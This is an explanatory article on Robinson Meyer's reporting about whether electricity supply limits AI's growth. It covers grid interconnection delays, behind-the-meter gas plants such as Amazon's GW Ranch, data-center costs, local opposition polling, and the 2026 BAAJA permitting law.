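# Robinson Meyer on whether energy limits the growth of AI

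## Who Robinson Meyer is and how his view of AI's electricity demand changed

Robinson Meyer is an American journalist who covers energy and climate change. He is the founding executive editor of Heatmap News, a media company that reports on the energy transition, and hosts its podcast, Shift Key. He also contributes to the Opinion section of The New York Times, according to Climate One's *Robinson Meyer*. According to an earlier biography, Aspen Ideas' *Robinson Meyer*, he had written for The Atlantic since 2011 and co-founded its climate section. He first covered technology, and was touring data centers as a reporter in 2015. In Heatmap's *How AI Ate the American Economy* (2026), he said that he and his editor-in-chief now joke that they never expected to spend so much time on the subject.

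Since 2024, Meyer has repeatedly examined how far electricity supply holds back artificial intelligence. His interviews and articles include several answers: the grid is too slow, developers can get around it by building their own gas plants, and neighbors' consent is now harder to get than power. Many of these answers come from his guests, and Meyer himself asks questions more often than he makes claims. He has publicly changed his mind on the most basic question, whether AI would need much electricity at all.

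### What it would mean for energy to limit AI

AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of computer chips. The industry measures the big ones in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*, the Stargate data center project will draw 1.2 gigawatts, as much as 313,000 typical American homes at their peak. In Heatmap's *How to Understand America's Gigantic Natural Gas Buildout* (2026), Meyer described an Amazon-backed 7.6-gigawatt gas plant in Texas that would be the biggest power plant in the country, about half a gigawatt larger than the Grand Coulee Dam.

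Gigawatts measure the rate at which a site draws power. Forecasters measure the energy it uses over a year in terawatt-hours. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours.

A few more terms recur in the debate. Load is the electricity that customers draw, and load growth is a rise in that amount. Interconnection is the process of studying, approving and building a link between the grid and a new power plant or large customer, and the projects waiting for it form the interconnection queue. Transmission means the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. Permitting covers the local, state or federal government approvals that a project needs before construction. Speed to power is how soon a data center site can get the electricity it needs. Developers who cannot wait may turn to on-site gas, also called behind-the-meter gas, meaning gas-fired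 generators at the data center that serve it directly. Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centers, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

"Energy limits AI" can mean at least three things. It can mean a fixed ceiling, where the supply of power is limited and AI stops growing once it has used it all. It can mean a delay, where the power exists or will exist but arrives after the building and the chips are ready. Or it can mean a higher price, where a developer pays more to get power on time. People switch between these meanings, which have very different consequences. Works in Progress calls the availability of electricity the primary bottleneck but denies that there is an energy shortage. It attributes the bottleneck to delays in connecting new data centers.

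Economists and policy analysts speak of a binding constraint, meaning the limit that, if eased alone, would let AI computing grow faster. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applies the phrase to electricity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Its evidence is that developers care far more about getting power quickly than about its price or access to land, and that they face waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia. This is again evidence of a delay, and of developers who would gladly pay to shorten it. Meyer talks about bottlenecks instead, so asking whether energy is *the* binding constraint applies a term to his work that he doesn't use.

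For example, a hypothetical company starts building a data center campus and applies for a grid connection on the same day. If construction takes two years and the connection takes five, the finished campus sits without power for three years. If the company instead uses on-site gas that is ready after two and a half years, the wait falls to six months, but the company also has to pay whatever the gas plant costs above the price of grid electricity.

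While the same campus depends on the grid, power is the "binding" constraint, meaning the one that determines when the campus can start running. Finishing construction in one year instead of two would only lengthen the wait for power from three years to four, whereas a grid connection in four years instead of five would let the campus start a year sooner. If the company used gas power, available after two and a half years, but the chips didn't arrive until the end of year three, the chips would be the binding constraint instead.

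A delay does more harm the faster an industry is growing. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects and forecasts energy data, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If an industry growing at that pace fell three years behind schedule, it would at any given time be less than a third of the size it would otherwise have been. A six-month delay would make it a little under a fifth smaller. A delay of constant length doesn't lower the growth rate, but one that keeps getting longer does, and begins to look like a limit on growth.

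### April 2024: reasons to doubt the forecasts

Energy can limit AI's growth only if AI needs a great deal of power, and in the spring of 2024 that was still in dispute. Utilities and technology companies were saying that AI would overwhelm electricity markets. For the tenth episode of Shift Key, Meyer and his co-host Jesse Jenkins, a professor of energy systems engineering at Princeton, invited Jonathan Koomey, a skeptical independent researcher who studies the energy use of information technology. Koomey dates the conversation to April 3 in *I appeared on the Shift Key Podcast on April 3, 2024*. Shift Key's episode page, *A Skeptic's Take on AI and Energy Growth*, asks whether the warnings were true or "a sales pitch meant to build more gas plants".

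Koomey starts by noting that people have worried about computing's electricity use before and been badly wrong. His favorite example, which he also gave on another podcast in Latitude Media's *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth*, is a 1999 claim that the internet would come to use half of US electricity. The internet did take over much of the economy, but it never used anything close to half of the country's electricity.

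Efficiency explains a good part of that failure. The electricity that computing uses is the amount of work done multiplied by the energy each unit of work takes. If the work doubles and the energy per unit halves, total electricity use stays the same. A forecaster who projects growth in the work but ignores gains in efficiency will keep predicting a crisis. Meyer later recalled that in 2024, just as talk of massive load growth was starting, the chipmaker Nvidia was announcing a new chip that used 90% or even 99% less electricity. Nobody could be sure at the time that the load growth would happen.

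A regulated US utility generally earns a return on what it invests in plants and wires, so when it forecasts soaring demand, it is also making a case for being allowed to build. In *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again*, Koomey recommended another podcast's treatment of the subject and summarized it by saying there were many reasons to think that the utilities spreading alarm did so out of self-interest, using data that were "at best incomplete". The following year, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) again questioned reports of "explosive" demand.

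These were decent arguments, but each had limits. Past false alarms are a reason to start out skeptical, but they don't show whether this alarm is false. Efficiency gains keep electricity use flat only while computing grows no faster than the savings. And a utility with a motive to exaggerate may still be right that demand will grow, even if it overstates by how much.

### Does cheaper computing mean less electricity?

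The efficiency argument got its hardest test in January 2025 from DeepSeek, an AI model from a Chinese hedge fund. DeepSeek's engineers had found ways to split tasks across chips and to begin one step before the previous one had finished, so little of the hardware sat idle. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* reports that the company was about to charge less than a tenth of what the American developer Anthropic charged for its Claude model. Investors sold Nvidia shares heavily. If good AI needed less computing, the world would presumably need fewer chips and fewer power plants.

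Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, drew the opposite conclusion: "Jevons paradox strikes again!" The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century English economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's use of coal, because people would find many more uses for cheaper steam power. Energy analysts at Morgan Stanley agreed that the paradox seemed to apply to AI computing, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025). On the day of their note, while investors were still nervous, the oil company Chevron and the turbine maker GE Vernova said they were building power plants next to data centers, with enough output for 3 million homes.

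A year later, in a Heatmap webinar recorded on February 23, 2026, Meyer asked Peter Freed, who had directed energy strategy at Meta for ten years, whether the paradox had been borne out. Freed said it had. Efficiency was improving in the buildings, the algorithms and above all the chips, "and AI consumption only continues to climb". (Freed also doubted that power was the main bottleneck, which is a separate claim.) Meyer added that the efficient chips of two years earlier were now in use, and the load growth story had not gone away.

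If a chip uses 90% less electricity for a given task, the number of tasks must rise more than tenfold before total use goes up. At 99%, it must rise more than a hundredfold. Those are a manufacturer's headline figures as Meyer remembered them, and he added that the new chips were still expensive and scarce, so plenty of computing presumably ran on older ones. That makes the observation weaker than it sounds, though the direction is not in doubt. The IEA reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that power use per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Data centers still used 17% more electricity in 2025, while global electricity demand grew 3%.

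It is less clear whether this is the Jevons paradox. Jevons claimed that use goes up *because* each unit gets cheaper. The IEA describes efficiency, wider uptake and new model abilities as three separate trends. The new abilities open up more energy-hungry uses, such as AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. People may be using more AI simply because it has become good enough to be worth using. Even Freed, who thinks the paradox holds for AI, said that it has applied only selectively in the past. Meyer's observation fits either explanation, but more efficient chips will never relieve the grid if lower prices drive the growth. They do relieve it if ability drives the growth, because demand would be even higher without them.

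### November 2026: "how wrong I was"

On November 23, 2026, while introducing an interview with Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, Meyer reminded listeners of the Koomey episode. He said he had come away from it thinking there were "very rational reasons to be skeptical" of AI as a major new user of energy, and then said "how wrong I was". He wrote on the Heatmap episode page that AI and its electricity use had "exploded onto the American economy".

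Meyer told Clements that by the middle of 2024, people in the field more or less knew that load growth was coming back. They expected it to come from ordinary economic growth, new factories, electric vehicles and a general switch to electricity, so part of the surprise was the source of the growth.

The figure Meyer cited came from the IEA's World Energy Outlook, published the week before, which projected that computing's energy demand would double worldwide by 2030, with AI data centers responsible for 75% of the increase. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) puts the resulting total at about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. The increase is therefore roughly 500 terawatt-hours, and AI's share is about 375, equal to some 43 gigawatts running continuously. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports from the same outlook that 93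 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, which is at least of the same order. The load is also very uneven. Hyperscale data centers already account for 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four US states, according to *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026).

Meyer was right to retract his earlier skepticism about forecasts, given the 17% rise in 2025 and the 50% rise at AI-focused sites. Those increases are better evidence against his skepticism than a forecast for 2030, which is an odd thing to cite for that purpose. The efficiency gains that skeptics pointed to did arrive, but they were not large enough to prevent the increases.

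But he may have conceded slightly too much. Koomey's complaint about inflated forecasts has held up better than his doubts about growth, since total demand can soar even while particular forecasts are far too high. In February Freed guessed that perhaps 10% of the data center projects proposed around the country would ever become fully built campuses, and a utility that counts all of them will forecast too much load. Koomey now emphasizes uncertainty. In *Understanding AI Energy Use* (2026), he and Masanet argue that every effect of deploying AI is deeply uncertain and that many assessments lack rigor.

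Meyer's new position is still hedged. He called the financing of the boom confused at times, but judged that the new use of energy does seem to be economically valuable. He expects computing's share of the world's energy use to keep rising even as computing becomes more efficient, though this forecast about demand leaves open whether supply can keep up. The 2025 figures count electricity that was actually supplied, so the growth that changed Meyer's mind also rules out the simplest version of an energy limit, in which AI had already hit a ceiling.

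## How far grid delays and equipment shortages slow AI, and the turn to on-site gas

Energy supply has not capped AI's growth so far, but it may be delaying it. Few people in the industry deny that American grid connections are slow. They disagree about whether this slows AI, because a developer who can't get a connection may be able to use an on-site gas plant instead. Freed, the former Meta energy director, discussed what holds data centers back with Meyer in February 2025 and February 2026, and he has never thought that power would be the main constraint.

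### Where the time goes

When a developer with land, money and a customer asks the local utility for a gigawatt, the grid operator first has to study how the new load would change power flows and whether the existing equipment could handle it. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, describes a first-come, first-served line in which valuable projects get stuck behind less important ones. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. A data center can be delayed both by the wait for the plants meant to supply it and by the wait for its own connection, for which Freed uses five or seven years as an example.

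In *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, King, Bower and colleagues (2026) count more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting in the same process for a grid connection at the end of 2025. Anthropic expects the whole US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, a fortieth of that. The comparison overstates what the queue could supply, since some of the projects are speculative and 85% of the capacity is renewables and storage, which don't deliver their full output around the clock. Still, it is central to Gillett's argument that America has the electricity but can't get it to the data centers.

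If the study shows that the new demand would overload a substation or a line, somebody has to build a bigger one while the developer waits. The utility also takes a risk, because the developer may abandon the project after the utility has paid for the work. If Freed is right that only a tenth of proposed campuses will be finished, the utility has reason to be cautious.

New transmission is the slowest step. A high-voltage interstate line takes ten years on average, if it gets built at all, according to King and colleagues, and 2021 to 2024 were the four slowest years of construction since at least 2010. The most detailed kind of federal environmental review takes a median of 34 months for a transmission project, less than a third of those ten years, so reviews explain only part of the delay. King and colleagues also point to weak planning requirements and unclear rules about who pays. The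 same kind of review takes a median of 15 months for a pipeline, which gives a developer one more reason to bring gas to the site instead of electricity.

Freed said that transformers, which change the voltage of the power, and circuit breakers, which cut the current when something goes wrong, have long lead times, though manufacturers are expanding production. Gas turbines were already a worry at the time of his first interview, in Shift Key's *What's Really Holding Back New Data Centers*, and a year later he called them "still relatively constrained". He was also hearing that construction workers, especially skilled electricians, had become very scarce in many markets.

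A developer who builds an on-site power plant instead of connecting to the grid skips the study, the upgrades and the new lines, at least for a while. But the campus still needs transformers, breakers and electricians, and the developer must also compete for turbines.

The people who buy and sell the chips tend to agree with the grid argument. Gillett quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, predicting that every future data center will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, similarly judged in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) that power would probably limit scaling first, followed by chip manufacturing.

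### Freed's answer

In the February 2026 webinar that Heatmap published, Meyer asked Freed what the biggest bottleneck was. Freed replied that five people in the industry would give five different answers. He himself thought the power sector, "not necessarily the utility sector", would meet AI's demand, and that it "might just look different than we thought". Freed can therefore accept everything above about the interconnection queue and still deny that power is the key bottleneck.

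The hardware looks different. The standard large gas plant is a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. It is efficient, but it needs large turbines that are in high demand, so developers have turned to other equipment that runs on gas. Some use reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a truck's. Others use aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, or simple-cycle turbines, which have no steam stage. The smaller engines burn more fuel for each unit of electricity, a drawback Freed openly acknowledged.

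Reliability is a harder problem for data centers that generate their own power. Engineers measure it in "nines": 99.9% uptime allows almost nine hours of outage a year, while 99.999% allows about five minutes. A grid provides much of this reliability because its many plants back one another up. Data centers have always had indoor batteries, but those last between a minute and a half and five minutes, enough to cover a brief interruption. A campus running on its own generators may need much larger batteries, and developers are buying ordinary lithium-ion ones that last two or four hours. Not every customer insists on this much reliability, and Freed said that cost drives the choice as much as anything.

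Meyer remarked that people in the climate world are used to pairing batteries with solar panels, not with gas. Freed explained that getting grid-quality power out of a standalone gas plant is already extremely complicated, and that most developers regard wind or solar as one more complication. Google is the main exception. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (Patel, 2026) describes a site that will combine a data center with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar, storage and gas. The project shows that a mixed plant is possible, but not that it is quicker.

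### Plants that wait for the grid

Almost all of these projects are what Freed calls "bridge to grid". The developer builds a gas plant to run the data center now and expects a grid connection later. In the projects he knows, the plant covers all of the planned load, so the developer doesn't rely on the utility to supply any of it on time.

Using on-site gas as a bridge until the grid connection arrives is easier because data centers fill up slowly. Staff have to install the computers, turn them on and get them working together. Freed said the old rule of thumb was 50 megawatts every 90 days. At that pace, a one-gigawatt campus takes about five years to reach full load, which is as long as some grid connections take. The pace has since picked up, but developers still don't need the whole gigawatt on opening day and can add small engines as the load grows.

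Once the grid connection arrives, the developer has a spare power plant. VoltaGrid, which has supplied Elon Musk's xAI, often trucks its generators to the next project. Other plants may become backup, running only 20 or 30 hours a year for testing, or may help supply other customers on the grid. Freed gave the example of a site with 500 megawatts of its own generation and a 500-megawatt grid connection, where the utility might let the data center grow to 750 megawatts and use the remaining capacity at times of peak demand.

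Freed predicted that data centers with large on-site gas plants would probably get grid connections sooner in Texas. He said that under a state law known as SB6, a new data center can't connect to the grid unless somebody adds new generation somewhere. A developer with a large gas plant can tell the grid operator that the plant will cover the data center's entire load if necessary.

### Using the hours when the grid has room

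A data center may also be able to connect sooner, without waiting for new plants, if it can stop using grid power during the hours when the grid is most strained. Utilities build for those hours, such as an August afternoon or a December morning, and have energy to spare in most others. If the strained hours came to 50 a year, for example, the data center would go without grid power 0.6% of the time.

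Google has shown repeatedly that it can do this by slowing down its computing. Few other companies have managed it at scale, and Freed doubts that the economics generally work, which seems plausible because the chips cost far more than the power. He expects most projects to use batteries instead, which reduce the load on the grid when power is short while the computers run as normal. Batteries help with a shortage that lasts a few hours, but not with one that lasts days or with a missing power line.

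The grid operator also has to accept the arrangement, and Gillett argues that the rigid conditions of the connection process don't reward plants for being willing to cover their own needs for short periods. Freed made much the same point when he said that all the puzzle pieces were on the table but nobody had yet put them together in a repeatable way. He added that flexibility runs out once enough data centers have taken up the spare hours, and somebody then has to add more energy to the system. He thinks renewables would be the fastest and cheapest way to do that.

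The largest AI training runs are especially hard to supply because they need so much power in one place. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI, forecasts that a single leading run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Epoch has outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

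### xAI, Amazon and the cost to the air

Meyer recalled that in early 2025, people believed only renewables could supply power quickly enough. Then, he said, xAI showed that a company could still get gas turbines if it "didn't care about the pollution" it was putting into an urban neighborhood. Meyer asked Freed whether that had changed the situation. Freed answered that some companies still care about clean power, but that he wasn't seeing much use of renewables to get data centers running faster.

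By the following autumn, the practice had spread to companies with much more to lose. In Heatmap's podcast of September 2, 2026, Meyer said that August had revealed "a new kind of natural gas build out". He cited Amazon's 7.6-gigawatt gas plant in West Texas and a 9.2-gigawatt project by OpenAI and Nvidia that made news a week later. Heatmap's *The U.S. Is Building Natural Gas Power Twice as Fast as China* (2026) reported a finding by the research group Global Energy Monitor that new gas power capacity in development in the US had doubled between January and July.

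Amazon's plant, GW Ranch, closely fits Freed's description. Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, found that it would use 35 turbines and start out entirely disconnected from the Texas grid. Amazon had previously run all its data centers on grid power. It said the campus would move to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow", which amounts to a bridge to grid. Workers were clearing the land by late July.

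The 7.65 gigawatts in the permit is the combined maximum of all the turbines, but the same permit describes a delivered output of 5 gigawatts. Meyer's comparison with the Grand Coulee Dam is fair as a comparison of capacity, though the data center would get about a third less power than that. The extra capacity isn't necessarily waste, because a plant with no grid behind it needs spare turbines for when others fail. Having to install those spares is one reason on-site power costs so much.

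The state permit allows GW Ranch to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which would make it the largest single source in the country. Thomas notes that companies rarely emit as much as their permits allow. If emissions fell in proportion to output, a plant delivering 5 gigawatts would emit about 22 million tons. Baddour (2026) reports in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* that a handful of such projects in Texas would together emit over 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, roughly as much as a mid-sized industrialized country. A bridge plant might emit for only a few years, but the operator decides what happens to it afterwards, and the phrase "as timelines allow" does not commit the operator to a date.

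### How much of the gas exists

Most of the on-site gas capacity that developers have announced is not yet under construction. In Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), Meyer and his colleague Jael Holzman report that developers have announced more than 150 gigawatts across the country. About 5 gigawatts, or roughly 3%, are operating. Another 16 are under construction, which brings the share operating or being built to about 14%.

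These numbers are less certain than they look. As Freed pointed out, the usual electricity statistics leave out the output of private plants that aren't connected to the grid, so trackers rely on permits and satellite images. In August, Thomas counted about 60 projects totaling 90 gigawatts, including only those announced since the start of 2025. He agrees that not all will be built, though he sees a growing share starting construction.

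The evidence does not yet show that Freed is right. Five gigawatts is useful, but it can't have gotten most of the industry out of the grid queue. The 21 gigawatts operating or under construction support him better. The IEA's projection implies that AI data centers worldwide will need some 43 more gigawatts of continuous power by 2030. American on-site gas alone could cover about half of that, or closer to a third if the other plants have as many spare turbines as GW Ranch. Even a third is a lot for an approach that was a curiosity in 2024, when, according to Freed, the deals weren't getting done. The remaining 130 gigawatts or so shouldn't count for much until somebody has ordered the turbines.

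Epoch AI's work has moved in Freed's direction, though not all the way. In 2025, its *Power demands of frontier AI training* still called it uncertain whether power for the largest training runs could grow as forecast by 2030. That December, four Epoch researchers published a piece on why power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Epoch's *AI energy use*, a collection of its findings, shows that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It's hard to see a severe power limit in that growth, but a record reflects the most fortunate site rather than a typical one. OpenAI's Stargate project, which Epoch expects to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026.

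### Why developers will pay

Even if on-site gas is a real option, it could fail if it costs too much. The best clue to how much cost matters is the debate over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a federal permitting bill that would also make data centers pay more for the grid. Its rules could double data centers' energy costs and raise overall project costs by 10%, according to Heatmap's account of a Rhodium analysis. If both figures describe the same case, energy makes up about a tenth of project costs.

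If the 10% increase instead came from energy costs rising by only 50%, energy would be a fifth of the total.

A rough check supports an electricity share of about a tenth of a data center's total cost. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years, which is a little over 10% of the combined cost of the data center and its power. Asterisk also gives operating costs of "millions of dollars" per megawatt per year, mainly for power, which would raise the share to perhaps a fifth. Prices and chip costs vary, so the estimate of a tenth has a wide margin of error, but electricity is not the largest cost under any plausible assumptions.

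If the chips last five years, $20 billion worth of them lose about $4 billion in value for every year they sit without power. That is more than the extra $3.5 billion the developer would spend by paying double for electricity over the chips' life. A sensible developer would wait to buy the chips, but would then have an empty building and lose customers. Amazon's chief executive told investors in July 2026 that the company had more demand for computing than it could supply.

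Transmission costs also look manageable for the industry. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than they otherwise might. The extra $35 billion is small compared with the $600 billion to $700 billion that Meyer expected the industry to invest in 2026 alone.

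So delay matters more than price, at least for companies whose customers are waiting. That is why Meyer and Holzman can call on-site fossil plants "enormously expensive to run" and still say that they seem to be winning. It also suggests that price won't determine whether developers return to the grid. Meyer and Holzman ask whether technology companies would return if BAAJA made the grid the fastest option again. On these numbers they should, even at double the energy cost. But new interstate lines take ten years on average, so a developer who needs power in 2028 has little reason to wait. Freed, though confident in gas, told Meyer that the way to change the mix was to build more transmission.

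## Local opposition and permitting law as limits on data centers

A developer who builds a gas plant instead of relying on the grid still needs a site for the campus, and a local government usually has to approve it. On November 25, 2026, Meyer and Holzman argued in Heatmap that this approval is now the biggest obstacle to the data center boom. They wrote that most projects that fail do so because a town, county or state refuses a permit, and that federal permitting matters much less.

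### How a town stops a data center

Local opposition usually works through zoning, the rules about what can be built where. If the rules don't already allow a data center on a site, the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, which the council or county board can reject. A moratorium stops officials from approving any data center for a set period.

By August 2026, Heatmap Pro, Heatmap's data service, had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that restrict or ban data centers, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). These restrictions leave most of the country open to data centers. Even if all 530 places were counties, they would make up only about a sixth of U.S. counties.

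States can close much larger areas to data centers at once. Lawmakers in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills by March. Oklahoma's would halt new construction until November 2029, and Georgia's would bar cities and counties from issuing permits until March 2027. New York's legislature passed a data center bill in June. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul instead paused state environmental permits for up to a year while officials study the effects.

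The prospect of tax revenue doesn't reliably persuade a town to accept data centers. Clements, the former federal regulator, told Meyer on the Heatmap News podcast about Hayden, Colorado, a town of 2,300 people whose coal plant is shutting down. The plant's property taxes cover more than 75% of the fire station's budget and more than half of the school system's. Hayden badly needs a new taxpayer, but a visit from a couple of data center developers led to a six-month moratorium.

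### What the cancellations add up to

Meyer and Holzman report that more than 100 data center projects, worth over $260 billion in proposed investment, fell through in 2026 after significant local pushback. Asterisk estimates that data centers cost $30 billion per gigawatt, which would put the lost projects at close to 9 gigawatts. That is about a fifth of the extra continuous power that the IEA's projection implies for AI data centers worldwide by 2030.

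But many of these projects might have failed anyway. In February, Freed guessed that "maybe 10%" of proposed projects would become full campuses. He told Heatmap that the others fail because developers get stuck in permitting, wait too long for a utility connection, or can't raise the money. A year earlier he had joked about "two guys in a pickup truck" who announced that they were data center developers and were then included in everybody's forecasts. If the canceled projects were typical of proposals, and only a tenth of them would otherwise have been built, local opposition prevented about $26 billion of data centers, or a little under one gigawatt.

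That figure is probably too low. Freed's 10% success rate already accounts for community opposition, so the rate without that opposition must be higher. Developers who reach a contested public hearing may also be more serious than average, though nobody seems to have measured this. The real loss is somewhere between $26 billion and $260 billion.

Local opposition is also easier to see than other obstacles. Freed pointed out that outsiders don't really see a project fail for commercial reasons, while dozens of protesters at a town hall meeting are hard to miss. Anyone counting failures will therefore find most of the local refusals and miss many of the others. A slow grid connection often delays a campus without killing it, so it may never appear in a count of cancellations. Local permitting can therefore be the most common visible cause of cancellations even if the grid delays the industry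 more.

Heatmap also has a commercial interest in the subject. Meyer opened the February webinar with an advertisement for its product Heatmap Pro, promising "data nobody else has" on the political risk that projects face. A company that sells such data benefits when the risk looks large. This doesn't make Heatmap's count wrong, but it makes an independent one valuable. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) put the projects that opposition had "stalled or blocked" at more than $100 billion in October. Both totals are minimums, so they don't necessarily conflict, but the university's is less than half of Heatmap's even though it includes stalled projects.

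A canceled project does not necessarily reduce the total amount of computing, because a company that loses a vote in one county can apply in the next, or choose a remote site with its own gas plant and few neighbors. It loses time and the money it spent on the first site. Meyer expects some data centers to end up outside the United States. Local opposition would slow AI as a whole only if places closed to data centers faster than developers could find new ones. Clements does expect the industry to build fewer data centers, more slowly, in the near term, though she gave no figure.

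### Three quarters opposed

Polling is the best evidence that places will keep closing to data centers. Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro from August 8 to 13, 2026, texting them a link to a web survey that asked whether they would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. Three quarters were opposed, and more than six in ten were strongly opposed. The margin of error was 2.3 percentage points.

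Heatmap had asked the question with identical wording three times before. In August 2025, 43% were in favor and 42% opposed. Opposition reached 51% in February and 70% in May. By October 2026 it had slipped to 71%, according to Meyer and Holzman, which may be the start of a decline or mostly noise. Meyer told Clements that opinion had moved by more than 40 points in a year, but on these figures opposition rose by 33 points, the number he gave when he first wrote about the poll.

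The opposition crosses party lines. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. Among rural voters, who live where many of the big campuses would go, the gap was 63 points.

Pollsters that don't sell to data center developers have found similar levels of opposition. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reported an early March Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans were opposed, with 48% of everyone surveyed strongly opposed. TechRadar (2026) reported a Decision Desk poll with 69% opposed. The lowest recent figure comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adult citizens in June and July and found 61% opposed. Heatmap's figure is at the top of the range, but any plausible correction would still leave a majority opposed.

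Most people who answered the polls have never had to decide whether to accept a data center nearby. Fortune (2026) reported that only 8% of Americans know for sure that they live near one, and another 15% think they might. The polls measure how a council member can expect voters to react when a developer proposes a data center.

### Is the objection really to AI?

Meyer told Clements that complaints about water, energy, carbon emissions and noise are "covering up the far deeper disquiet that people feel around artificial intelligence". He thinks people don't know whether they want AI to play a larger role in their lives, and a data center is the part of it that they can vote against. Clements agreed, calling data centers the "big box manifestations" of the country's angst over AI.

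If he is right, developers can't overcome local opposition with payments or better engineering. Closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, can cut a site's water use by orders of magnitude, and Clements called water the biggest misconception in the debate. Better lighting can keep glare out of people's dining rooms. Neither helps much with neighbors who dislike what the computers are for. Meyer noted that most Americans in Heatmap's polling wouldn't accept a payment in return for a data center, which is hard to explain if they mainly worry about costs.

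Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist, says in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) that people near proposed sites and people far from them are equally opposed, so this isn't ordinary NIMBYism ("not in my backyard"). Somebody who lives fifty miles away won't hear the fans but may still pay a higher electricity bill, so his finding counts against noise as the main cause of opposition but not against bills.

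The Annenberg survey fits Meyer's view less well. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while opinions of AI did not change. In the survey, 61% opposed a local data center, but 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, so at least 22% opposed a data center without expecting AI to do harm overall. Meyer could answer that people already uneasy about AI began opposing data centers as more towns received proposals, and 68% did say that the government had done too little to regulate AI. But that unease can't explain the sudden rise on its own, because it had not changed.

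The complaint about bills also has a basis in fact. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined transmission projects approved in 2024 across seven states in PJM, the largest US grid region, and found 130 whose only purpose was to connect private data centers. Together, these projects cost about $4.3 billion, and utilities charged more than 95% of that to all of their customers, including households, as NationofChange reported.

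Meyer is probably right that fixing the practical problems wouldn't end the opposition, but he probably goes wrong in treating those problems as mere cover. He told listeners that he doesn't necessarily expect the opposition to last forever, "although it could".

### What the new permitting law does

Congress took up one of these grievances, utility bills, in BAAJA. The Senate passed the act in November 2026, and the House passed it on December 1 by 249 votes to 176, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure* (2026). Williams (2026) reported in *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* that the majority included 46 Democrats. If they had all voted no, the act would have failed by 203 to 222. President Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*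 (2026).

Meyer and Holzman sort the parts that affect data centers into four groups. The transmission rules require utilities and grid operators to plan and build a much larger grid. They also let the federal government approve a power line when the ordinary process fails, a power it already has in stronger form for gas pipelines. A bigger grid helps data centers, but also electric cars, heat pumps, and the wind and solar farms that can't currently get their power to cities.

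The rules on grid costs apply only to data centers, cryptocurrency mines and similar computing sites. If a utility spends $200 million on a substation for a new campus and the developer then walks away, the utility's other customers can end up paying for it unless special protections are in place. BAAJA requires the developer to pay for the upgrade upfront. States may set stricter rules, and they or their utilities may auction spare grid capacity to data centers instead of giving it to whoever is first in line. Large computing sites must also report their energy use to the federal government; until now, reporting was voluntary. Meyer and Holzman call these the toughest federal electricity rules ever written for any type of energy user, and the rules could double a data center's energy costs.

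The law narrows states' power under the Clean Water Act to block gas pipeline routes that cross major rivers or wetlands. Some Democratic governors had used that power to stop pipelines altogether. Permits under the act will also last ten years instead of five. These changes could make it easier to supply on-site gas plants.

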